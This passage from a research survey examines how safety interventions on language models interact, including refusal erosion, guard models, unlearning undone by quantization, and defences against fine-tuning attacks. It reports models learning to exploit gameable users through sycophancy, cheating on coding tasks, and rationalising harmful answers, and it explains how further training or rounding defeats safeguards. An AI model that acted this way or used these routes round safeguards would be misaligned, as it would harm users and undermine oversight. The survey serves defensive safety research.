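| Mistral-7B, attack success | 69.6% | 1.0% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 2.8% | 28.0% | 7.9% | 17.3% |

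On Llama, the two interventions are nearly redundant, like the pair at the start of the section. Either one alone removes most of the harm, and the interaction is +33.6 points. Replay alone and both together differ by only 0.2 points, or half a prompt per run. On Mistral, the interaction is +29.0 points, but the effect of distillation reverses. It lowers attack success by 22.9 points on its own and raises it by 6.1 points when added to replay. This may be because staying close to the original model is much less safe for Mistral, which complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, than for Llama, which complied with 5.8%.

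Adding distillation to replay cuts over-refusal from 24.9% to 10.5% on Llama and from 28.0% to 17.3% on Mistral. Judged on attack success alone, however, distillation looks useless or harmful, so researchers who measured only harmful compliance would have removed it even though it kept the model usable.

The interactions remained large under a stricter control, matched for batching and number of updates, at +37.0 and +30.6 points. On a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the four attack rates were 15.4%, 1.2%, 2.1% and 2.5%, again far from additive, though these came from one task order. The main comparison used one seed, and the three-seed check covered one task order. Most of the uncertainty lies in the unprotected models, whose rates varied widely with task order. The two interventions also apply different training objectives to the same examples, so redundancy between them is less surprising than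 it would be between, say, data filtering and constitutional training.

Zbib and colleagues crossed a training intervention with a deployment one. They fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, and tested each model before and after fine-tuning, with and without a guard model (Llama Guard 3). The table shows how much switching the guard on changed the refusal rate for harmful prompts, in percentage points.

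| Model | Guard's effect before fine-tuning | Guard's effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | +0.5 | −3.1 |
| Fanar | +7.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama | +2.1 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 3B | +1.7 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 7B | +1.6 | −5.5 |

The interaction has the same sign in all five models, and in four of them the guard's effect reverses. Someone who tested the guard only on the original models would have recommended it for all five. The reversal is odd because a component that only blocks should not lower the refusal rate. The guard's replies may have replaced some refusals, or the automatic judge may not have counted them as refusals. Llama Guard 3 also does not officially support Arabic. The measured outcome is refusal, so a response that does not count as a refusal is not necessarily harmful. The table is good evidence that a guard needs retesting after the model behind it changes, but weak evidence about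 guards in general.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varies training at two stages, combining several pretraining methods with fine-tuning mixtures that contain 0% to 60% safety examples. Its persona-based pretraining kept its advantage at every share. Adding safety examples made jailbreaks less successful, with little further gain above 5%, but hardly changed results on two tests of the model's values, which depended mainly on pretraining. The two stages seem to have affected mostly different outcomes, which is when testing each stage separately is least misleading. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied identical SFT and DPO to four differently pretrained models and found that the differences from pretraining persisted. Because every model received both SFT and DPO, the comparison cannot show which of them preserved or weakened those differences.

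Sometimes one of the four versions is missing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies *inoculation prompting*, which explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows it less when not asked. The experiment includes models with no safeguard, with inoculation, and with inoculation followed by consistency training. It has none with consistency training alone, so it cannot measure the interaction between the two. The consistency training teaches the model to behave well even when the inoculation prompt returns. A model that never had inoculation has no such prompt to train against, so its consistency training would have to be a different treatment.

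## How later training preserves or erodes earlier safety training

SFT may teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but the next training stage adjusts the same weights for another purpose, such as more helpful answers or better arithmetic. Training for that purpose does not itself preserve the refusals. For example, the unprotected models that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained became less safe as they learned ordinary tasks.

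The damage also depends on the model that enters the later stage. Models with different weights can give nearly the same answers on a test, so two models with equal safety scores can change differently under the same further training. *Path dependence* means that the effect of a stage depends on the training before it. This is an interaction between stages, and it can involve earlier training whose effects no test has yet detected. A factorial table that records only whether each intervention is on or off also cannot show effects of order, because it puts A-then-B and B-then-A in the same cell.

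### Six branches of one model

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the last text in pretraining affects how well refusals survive later training. They started with an early saved copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, that had been trained on roughly 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They made six branches from this copy and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens from a different source, about 1% of the training so far.

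The sources were general web text, web text chosen by a different filter, normative text, safety text, mathematical web pages and synthetic educational text. The normative text discussed how AI models should behave and came from model specifications, writing on AI alignment, preference feedback and surveys of people's values. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

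All six branches then went through identical SFT and DPO. The SFT data contained 100,000 examples, including refusals of harmful requests. DPO used 60,000 preference pairs that favoured helpful answers and did not target safety. Lu and colleagues measured refusal on harmful prompts from three test sets, counting a response as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near its start. A trained classifier gave the same label as this rule on 97% to 99% of responses.

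After SFT, no branch's refusal rate on harmful prompts differed significantly from the safety branch's. The web branch refused 89.5% and the safety branch 88.2% (p = 0.069). A test with three seeds could easily miss a real difference, but the observed difference was in the web branch's favour, so it cannot explain why the safety branch refused more later on.

*Refusal erosion* is the refusal rate before a training stage minus the rate after it. The table shows the erosion that DPO caused, in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. It includes a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token copy to SFT, and it leaves out test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

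| Test set | No extra window | Web window | Safety window | Web minus safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The 8.2-point gap is an interaction contrast. Let R be the refusal rate. The web branch's erosion minus the safety branch's erosion is

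(R web, before − R web, after) − (R safety, before − R safety, after),

which rearranges to

R safety, after − R safety, before − R web, after + R web, before.

This has the same form as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. The two factors are replacing the web window with the safety window and applying DPO. Subtracting the erosion from the refusal rates after SFT gives approximate values for the four cells.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
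|---|---|---|---|
| Web window | 89.5% | 57.3% | −32.2 |
| Safety window | 88.2% | 64.2% | −24.0 |
| Effect of the safety window | −1.3 | +6.9 | +8.2 |

A developer who tested the safety window right after SFT would have seen no benefit, because the benefit appears only once DPO has started to remove refusals. The benefit also holds in relative terms. The safety branch kept about 73% of its refusals through DPO, compared with about 64% for the web branch. Failures to refuse roughly tripled in the safety branch and quadrupled in the web branch.

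The 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds. Those seeds varied SFT, DPO and the evaluation, but not the pretraining window, so they give little indication of how much the result would change if the windows were retrained. The safety corpus was small enough that the main run went through it 2.3 times. As a partial check, a new branch went through it only once, and it kept most of the protection.

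In the one seed that Lu and colleagues examined, DPO changed the weights of the safety branch and the other branch by almost the same amount. A direction in the model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal did not clearly separate the branches either, and the mechanism remains unknown.

### The content and position of the safety text

More pretraining of any kind helped slightly, as the first two columns of erosion rates show, but most of the other sources did no better than web text. After DPO, the safety branch refused significantly more than the web, alternative-web, normative and mathematical branches. Only the branch trained on synthetic educational text did not differ significantly from the safety branch, and it gained little protection on AdvBench.

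The normative text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but it gave only mild protection on two test sets and did worse than web text on the third. Copying refusal phrases therefore seems unlikely to explain the safety branch's advantage. Worked examples of harmful requests, bad answers and criticism of those answers protected refusals better than general discussion of good behaviour, at least in a model this small.

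Lu and colleagues then tested whether the timing of safety text matters by training two branches on the same safety text and the same alternative web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how much the effect of the safety text eroded under DPO.

| Order of the two windows | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety, then web | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

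The average difference is 15 points, although both branches had seen the same text. A further 500 million tokens of web pages removed most of the benefit. In this experiment, the safety text protected refusals from the next stage only if no other pretraining came between the two.

The protection also appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained both branches on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The branches reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. A second model, Pythia-1B, showed the same pattern under DPO, with drops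 of 25.3 and 10.5 points, though its two branches started from less similar refusal rates.

A model that keeps refusing after later training is not necessarily safer. On OLMo, the safety branch also refused more of the safe or borderline prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. In a separate check, its refusals eroded less than the other branch's, by 13.5 points on those prompts and 13.2 points on the unsafe XSTest prompts. The window therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse, including some unwanted refusals. A classifier of harmful outputs found at most a weak difference between the branches. The safety branch also scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability.

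The other large caveat is scale. The models scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option exam, which is about what guessing would give. Protection from the same 500-million-token window fell from 9.1 points when it came after 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 after 504 billion (standard deviation 4.5) and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token point also weakened the effect, which suggests that the window's share of total training matters. If so, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need a window of about 40 billion for a 1% share, and nobody has shown that this would work.

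By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a paper on training a model with documents about compassion, cites a finding by Tice and colleagues that alignment data worked somewhat less well near the end of training than mixed in throughout. This need not conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues, who never tested mixing and measured how well refusals survive a later stage.

### When to start safety pretraining

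In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety interventions began over a much longer run, pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began on data without harmful content, and the interventions started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

The interventions included rewriting harmful passages to explain why they were dangerous and turning the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses. One set of models was also trained on harmful text with a special tag inserted at random places. The tag makes it possible to generate responses with SafeBeam instead of ordinary top-k sampling. Top-k sampling draws each token from the most likely candidates, here the top ten. SafeBeam keeps ten partial responses and discards the half after which the model assigns the highest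 probability to the harm tag.

The best starting point depended on which method generated the responses.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreak suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

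The best starting point in pretraining therefore depends on the sampling method used at deployment. A team that chose its starting point with ordinary sampling and later switched to SafeBeam would have chosen the wrong one for most of these tests. This is probably because SafeBeam relies on the model accurately linking the tag to harmful content, and an early start gives the model longer to learn that link. Sam and colleagues found evidence that supports this explanation: a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activity of models with an early start, especially when training had included the tag.

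With ordinary sampling, the base model trained without harmful material or safety interventions was the least safe of the four, so keeping harmful text out of training is not necessarily the safest choice.

The experiment does not isolate timing, because the interventions continued until the end of pretraining and models that started earlier therefore saw more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That rules out the explanation that more is always better, but a useful amount of data combined with some effect of timing could produce the same pattern. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens. The error bands for ordinary sampling appear to come from repeated sampling of responses, so the variation between pretraining runs is unknown.

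### One preference objective after another

Developers can add a new objective to a finished model by running DPO again on new preference data. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied how this affects the earlier objective. They used four datasets with two objectives each and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each pair of objectives in both orders. They trained only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) and left the original weights fixed.

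Their main measure is the *reward margin*. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l it is

β × [log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π₀(w)/π₀(l))],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant. A positive margin means that training has strengthened the preference for the better response.

The second training stage's effect on the first objective ranged from substantial loss to large gains. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, training on helpfulness and then harmlessness cut the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of 68.8%. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6%. On UltraFeedback, where the objectives were instruction following and honesty, the second stage improved the first objective in both orders.

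Loss of an earlier objective does not by itself show an interaction, because harmlessness training, for example, might lower helpfulness by the same amount in a model that never had helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues evaluated both objectives after every stage, so their published results allow a comparison of the two cases. The table shows how much training on the second objective changed the margin for the first, both in a fresh model and in a model already trained on the first.

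| First objective, whose margin is measured | Second objective | Change in a fresh model | Change after the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | Coherence | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | Verbosity | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
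| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | Honesty | +6.152 | +6.919 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | Instruction following | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The largest proportional loss involved almost no interaction on this scale. Harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin by about half a point whether or not helpfulness training had come first. A developer could have predicted that loss by testing harmlessness training alone, provided that the test measured helpfulness. By contrast, verbosity training hardly affected coherence in a fresh model but removed about a fifth of the gain from earlier coherence training, an interaction that separate tests would have missed.

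How the objectives appear to interact also depends on the measure. Bhandari and colleagues also report the share of response pairs on which the model's preference improved over the original model's. In UltraFeedback, honesty training alone raised this share for instruction following from the neutral 50% to 85.8%. After instruction-following training, it added only 2.7 points because the share was already 85.1%. The two objectives look nearly additive by margin but heavily redundant by share. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the measures moved in opposite directions. Harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered the share of improved pairs from 67.3% to 57.4%, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others in the average.

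Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage directly opposed the first. They compared the directions in which the two objectives would change the adapter weights and found them almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. This counts against direct opposition, though small opposing components could still add up over hundreds of steps. The experiment used one model and one listed seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

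### Reinforcement learning on eleven models

Earlier safety training can limit which behaviors reinforcement learning strengthens, because a model will rarely be rewarded for a response it almost never produces. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how far this protection extends by using GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments.

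In each environment, a language model played users and rewarded responses the user would like. Half the users rewarded good advice, and the other half were "gameable", meaning they liked responses that would harm them or flatter their views. Safe responses, such as asking questions, could also score well with gameable users. Eshuijs and colleagues compared how much more harmful or sycophantic the model being trained became with gameable users than with the others, and used the largest gap during training as their measure.

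In Therapy Talk, where the model acts as a life coach, larger models learned less of this exploitation. The rank correlation between model size and the exploitation gap was −0.84. Larger models learned more of it in Action Advice, where a general chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time, with a correlation of +0.81. The correlation was +0.72 in an environment about political questions, where exploitation meant agreeing with the user's ideology.

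To find the cause of the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Then stating the user's vulnerability explicitly in the prompt had an unreliable effect. Finally, they made both kinds of user write in the same style, and the correlation approached the one in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that they want approval.

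Two 7-billion-parameter base models, with no instruction or safety training, learned as much exploitation as the smallest chat models, so size alone does not explain the protection in Therapy Talk. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. Because chat models have also had instruction training, the comparison supports the slightly broader claim that instruction training, safety training or both provide the protection.

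Most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict exploitation. A sycophancy test predicted it well in Action Advice (correlation −0.87, with higher test scores meaning safer models) but not in Therapy Talk (+0.31). DiscrimEval, a discrimination test, correlated significantly with exploitation in two environments, but with opposite signs. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 21 combinations of benchmark and environment, so only the sycophancy result deserves much weight. That result is also plausible, because exploitation in Action Advice depends on guessing what the user wants to hear.

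The models' behaviour before training did not predict the outcome any better. Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started Therapy Talk with an exploitation gap of zero, and the 4-billion model ended with a larger gap than the two smaller models in its family. As in the final-window experiment, models that behaved the same at the start of a stage behaved very differently by the end. These results come from simulated users and models of at most 14 billion parameters, and may not hold for larger models.

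### Constitutional training in combination

Constitutional training has always had several stages. Anthropic's original 2022 method started with a model trained to be helpful. In the first stage, the model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught it to give the rewritten answers directly. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, an AI system chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle, and those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The first stage made acceptable answers common enough for the second to reinforce.

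OpenAI later used written rules to replace refusal training rather than supplement it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also has an SFT stage and a reinforcement learning stage. During SFT the model learns to reason about a written safety policy and choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal. During reinforcement learning the reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a policy compliance score, each from 0 to 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

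Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with this method and the other with refusal training. The new method was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The comparison is good evidence for choosing between the two methods, but it cannot show whether they interact because it lacks a model trained with both and a model trained with neither.

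More recent work introduces written principles earlier in the pipeline. *Midtraining* continues pretraining on documents about the desired behaviour, before the model learns to follow instructions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed results on whether its effects last. Researchers at Anthropic found that the benefits of documents about a constitution could persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that midtraining effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

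Baines and colleagues invented a shipping office in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trade runs. The clerk can follow a fair-allocation charter or choose the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same crew. When the policies later led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

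Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change. The result is less surprising than the ratio of 164 examples to 190 million tokens suggests, because the other 98% of the fine-tuning data fitted both policies equally well and only those 164 examples distinguished between them. But real fine-tuning data could easily contain a few such examples by accident.

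The benefit of midtraining also depended on which rules fine-tuning covered. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules. Models with and without charter midtraining learned those five equally well. On the two rules that fine-tuning left out, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

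The type of later training also mattered. On a third model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34% when SFT followed, but by only 8% when reinforcement learning without written reasoning followed instead. Most conditions in these experiments had one seed, and choosing crews in an invented world is very different from refusing dangerous requests.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closer to testing a real combination of interventions. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that already refuses harmful requests, and trained it further on documents about a short constitution and with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning based on that constitution. The original model already gave no harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests, so the extra training made no difference there. On disguised requests, which the original model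 sometimes answered, the constitutional models did better. A test with only plain requests would have made the original safety training and the constitutional training look redundant. However, two of the three constitutions they tried led to somewhat more harmful actions in a test of AI agents.

Reinforcement learning that directly rewarded breaking the constitution's rules was a much harsher test than DPO for helpfulness. Halfway through, the constitutional models gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests in the form that training had rewarded, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end the two rates were about equal. Continuing to reward following the constitution on other prompts held the final rate to 65%. A version trained on a constitution without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so that rule did not cause the delay.

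Some effects of the constitutional training lasted. After reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, the constitutional models lied hardly more than before, unlike the original model. After separate training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, they still cheated less than the original model on unrelated written tasks. But when the constitutional models gave harmful answers, 92% of those answers came with reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Khursheed and colleagues also tried reminding the models of their constitution, but this did not restore their refusals.

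## Data filtering, unlearning and compression in one model

After safety training, developers change a model's weights through further training, and also by removing dangerous knowledge, correcting outdated facts and compressing the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these steps can disturb the effects of another, and their order can change the result.

### What each method changes

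| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | The pretraining text, before the model learns from it |
| Unlearning | The trained weights, to remove knowledge of a chosen subject |
| Circuit breaking | The internal activity that harmful text produces in the model |
| Knowledge editing | Selected weights, to replace particular facts |
| Pruning | A share of the weights, which become zero |
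| Quantization | The precision of the weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4 |

The unlearning method *gradient ascent* trains the model to assign lower probability to the correct next token in text about the unwanted subject. This can damage the model's general language ability, so *gradient difference* adds a second objective that preserves predictions on unrelated text. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) disrupts the activations of a chosen layer when the input concerns the unwanted subject.

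Circuit breaking is similar to RMU but acts on several layers. It trains small added matrices that make the model's activations for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction and leave its activations for harmless text unchanged.

### Measuring the effect of order

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama-3 8B, applying each pair of methods in both orders and varying the amount of compression. The models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how such methods can interact than of which pairs conflict in current models.

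They proposed two measures. Let s₁₂ be the success score, from 0 to 1, when method 1 comes before method 2, and s₂₁ the score in the reverse order. At a single level of compression,

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁₂, s₂₁)

order sensitivity = |s₁₂ − s₂₁|.

The first measures how far the better order falls short of perfect success, and the second measures how much the order matters. Over a range of compression levels, the first is the area above the higher of two curves, and the second is the area between them. The paper's equation for order-free error has a minimum where the one here has a maximum. The minimum appears to be a misprint, because the paper's text describes a maximum and only a maximum reproduces its results.

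One pair combines MEMIT, which edits facts, with Wanda, which prunes weights. The outcome is edit success, a score for how closely the model's answers match the new facts. When Wanda removed 25% of the weights, edit success was 0.7011 if editing came first and 0.9459 if pruning came first. Therefore,

order-free error = 1 − 0.9459 = 0.054

order sensitivity = |0.7011 − 0.9459| = 0.245.

The paper lists these as 0.05 and 0.24. Using the minimum would have given an error of 0.30.

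This pair illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is weak evidence that order matters. Pruning more heavily, by removing 35% of the weights, gave scores of 0.85 and 0.86 in the two orders. Order also made almost no difference on two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. In a separate experiment, Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited Llama-3, pruned it and then applied RMU, and edit success was 0.995. Unlearning hazardous knowledge is very unlikely to have restored edits lost to pruning, so the score of 0.70 may be specific to one run.

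Order had a clearer effect on facts edited by ordinary fine-tuning, which reached an edit success of 0.99 without compression.

| Compression | Edit, then compress | Compress, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Even at the same precision, the better order depends on the quantization method. Editing first works better with GPTQ, while editing last works better with AWQ. A general benchmark would have missed the effect of order. For MEMIT and Wanda, edit success differed by 24 points between the two orders, but MMLU accuracy was 58.9% in one and 59.2% in the other.

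Some pairs, such as MEMIT and RMU, combined without difficulty. Their order changed edit success by only 0.01, and the difference was just as small when both methods changed the same layers. With fine-tuned edits and gradient difference, edit success was 0.99 in one order and about 0.32 in the other. Changing the same layers is therefore a poor predictor of whether two methods conflict. Kolbeinsson and colleagues attribute the success of MEMIT and RMU to precision, since each mostly affects the subject it targets.

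Neither metric measures an interaction as this report defines it, because neither uses the result of applying one method alone. Gradient ascent, for example, left the model with 46% accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge, both before and after light pruning. Gradient ascent's poor order-free error comes from weak unlearning, and pruning did not make it worse.

### Unlearning before and after compression

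The test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP, a set of four-option questions on biology and cybersecurity. Lower accuracy is better, and guessing gives 25%. The published order-free error for WMDP is the lower of the two accuracies, so its practical best value is about 0.25.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also published results for each method alone, which makes it possible to calculate the interaction between RMU and 4-bit GPTQ.

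| | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58% | 62% |
| RMU only | 29% | 57% |
| GPTQ only | 56% | 60% |
| RMU, then GPTQ | 27% | 53% |
| GPTQ, then RMU | 45% | 58% |

RMU alone lowers WMDP accuracy by 29 points and GPTQ alone lowers it by 2, so if the effects were additive, applying both would give 27% accuracy. Applying RMU first gives exactly that result. Applying GPTQ first gives accuracy 18 points higher, because RMU removes only 11 points from the compressed model.

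The settings for RMU may be partly responsible. Kolbeinsson and colleagues chose them by a search on Llama-3 8B, in which most settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model. Settings that suit the original model may be too weak for a compressed one. The higher MMLU score when GPTQ comes first fits this explanation, since weaker unlearning should also do less damage to the model's other knowledge.

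The paper gives inconsistent advice on order, recommending unlearning before compression in its main results but early compression in an appendix on combining three methods. In that appendix, the two sequences that began with pruning left WMDP accuracy at about 31%, and the other four at about 28%. The main recommendation therefore has better support for removing hazardous knowledge, although one of the sequences that began with pruning had very high edit success.

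Unlearning first does not always work, however. The next table shows WMDP accuracy when Wanda removed 45% of the weights after unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 50% |
| RMU | 29% | 29% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | 46% |

Pruning with Wanda undid most of the effect of gradient difference. Before pruning, the two unlearning methods looked about equally good, with gradient difference slightly ahead. When SparseGPT pruned the gradient difference model to the same level of sparsity, WMDP accuracy was only 28%, so the problem is specific to combining gradient difference with Wanda. The results for gradient difference may also be unstable, because the model's MMLU score fell from 52% to 35% after 8-bit quantization, which had no measurable effect on the original model. Still, WMDP accuracy rose steadily as Wanda removed 25%, 35% and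 45% of the weights, which would be surprising if the recovery were only noise.

### How rounding can restore knowledge

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantization can also bring back knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this by rounding. With N bits, simple quantization divides the range of the weights into 2ᴺ steps of width

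Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

and rounds each weight to a nearby step. If unlearning moves a weight by much less than Δ, the old and new values will often round to the same number.

Suppose the weights range from −0.08 to 0.08 and unlearning changes each by 0.001. At 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.01. If the weights are evenly spread within the steps, about nine in ten will round to the same value as before. At 8 bits, Δ is about 0.0006, so every weight rounds to a different value. The 4-bit model can therefore be close to a compressed copy of the model before unlearning, even though the unlearned model passed its test before compression.

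Rounding might also explain why applying GPTQ before RMU worked so poorly. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed most such models again after editing or unlearning. The first compression rounds each weight, so a second compression with the same rounding steps reverses any change smaller than half a step. This fits the 8-bit results, where WMDP accuracy was 28% or 29% in either order. It does not fit the 4-bit AWQ results, where accuracy was 27% or 29% depending on the order, so rounding is at most part of the explanation.

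A higher learning rate makes the changes larger, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that this helped prevent recovery but could lower the model's general performance. *KUDA* (2026) tests a newer unlearning method by quantizing the unlearned models to 8 and 4 bits without further training. The forgetting mostly survived, though some measures fluctuated at 4 bits and the models lost some general ability. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method, with unlearning before compression, and the method's own developers ran the test. A developer who plans to release a compressed model should run the unlearning test on the compressed version.

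### Filtering and circuit breaking against different threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared data filtering with circuit breaking, then used both in the same model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology.

The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of keywords. The strong version discards every flagged document, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. The weak version does the same for most of training, but for the last 50 billion tokens a small classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps those it scores as harmless. The extra computation was less than 1% of that used for training.

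| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both hazard tests. O'Brien and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data still did better than chance when they could compare the options, but not noticeably better when they had to score each answer separately. Filtering caused no clear loss of general ability.

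Circuit breaking gave similar results to filtering on these tests, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model scored each answer separately. Based on these ordinary questions, a developer might reasonably expect the two interventions to be redundant.

The filtered models and those protected by circuit breaking behaved very differently under attack. One attack was further training by someone with the model's weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than the others could withstand. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the further training used ordinary encyclopaedia text, much as refusals can erode during unrelated training.

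The other threat was hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well from the passages, because filtering removes knowledge from the model but not its ability to use new text. Models with circuit breaking largely failed to answer the questions.

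| Defence | Further training | Information in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall resistance to the attacks. The combination also withstood prompts containing several worked examples and direct manipulation of the model's internal activity better than filtering alone did. Adding circuit breaking to filtering improved resistance to further training only slightly, if at all.

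The failure in the last column probably occurs because further training removes the circuit breaking, which protects against information in the prompt, and the prompt then supplies the knowledge that filtering withheld. Testing the combined defences separately against further training and against information in the prompt would have missed this failure.

Resistance to 10,000 training steps is also weaker protection than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing time. Their models were small, had no instruction training and performed worse than comparable open models. Stronger attacks than theirs might also have succeeded.

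### Coverage and the number of interventions

Whether filtering and circuit breaking show synergy depends on how one combines the results for different threats. The failure rates below are invented, for two interventions that each stop one threat.

| | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Average | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A only | 10% | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| B only | 80% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
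| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

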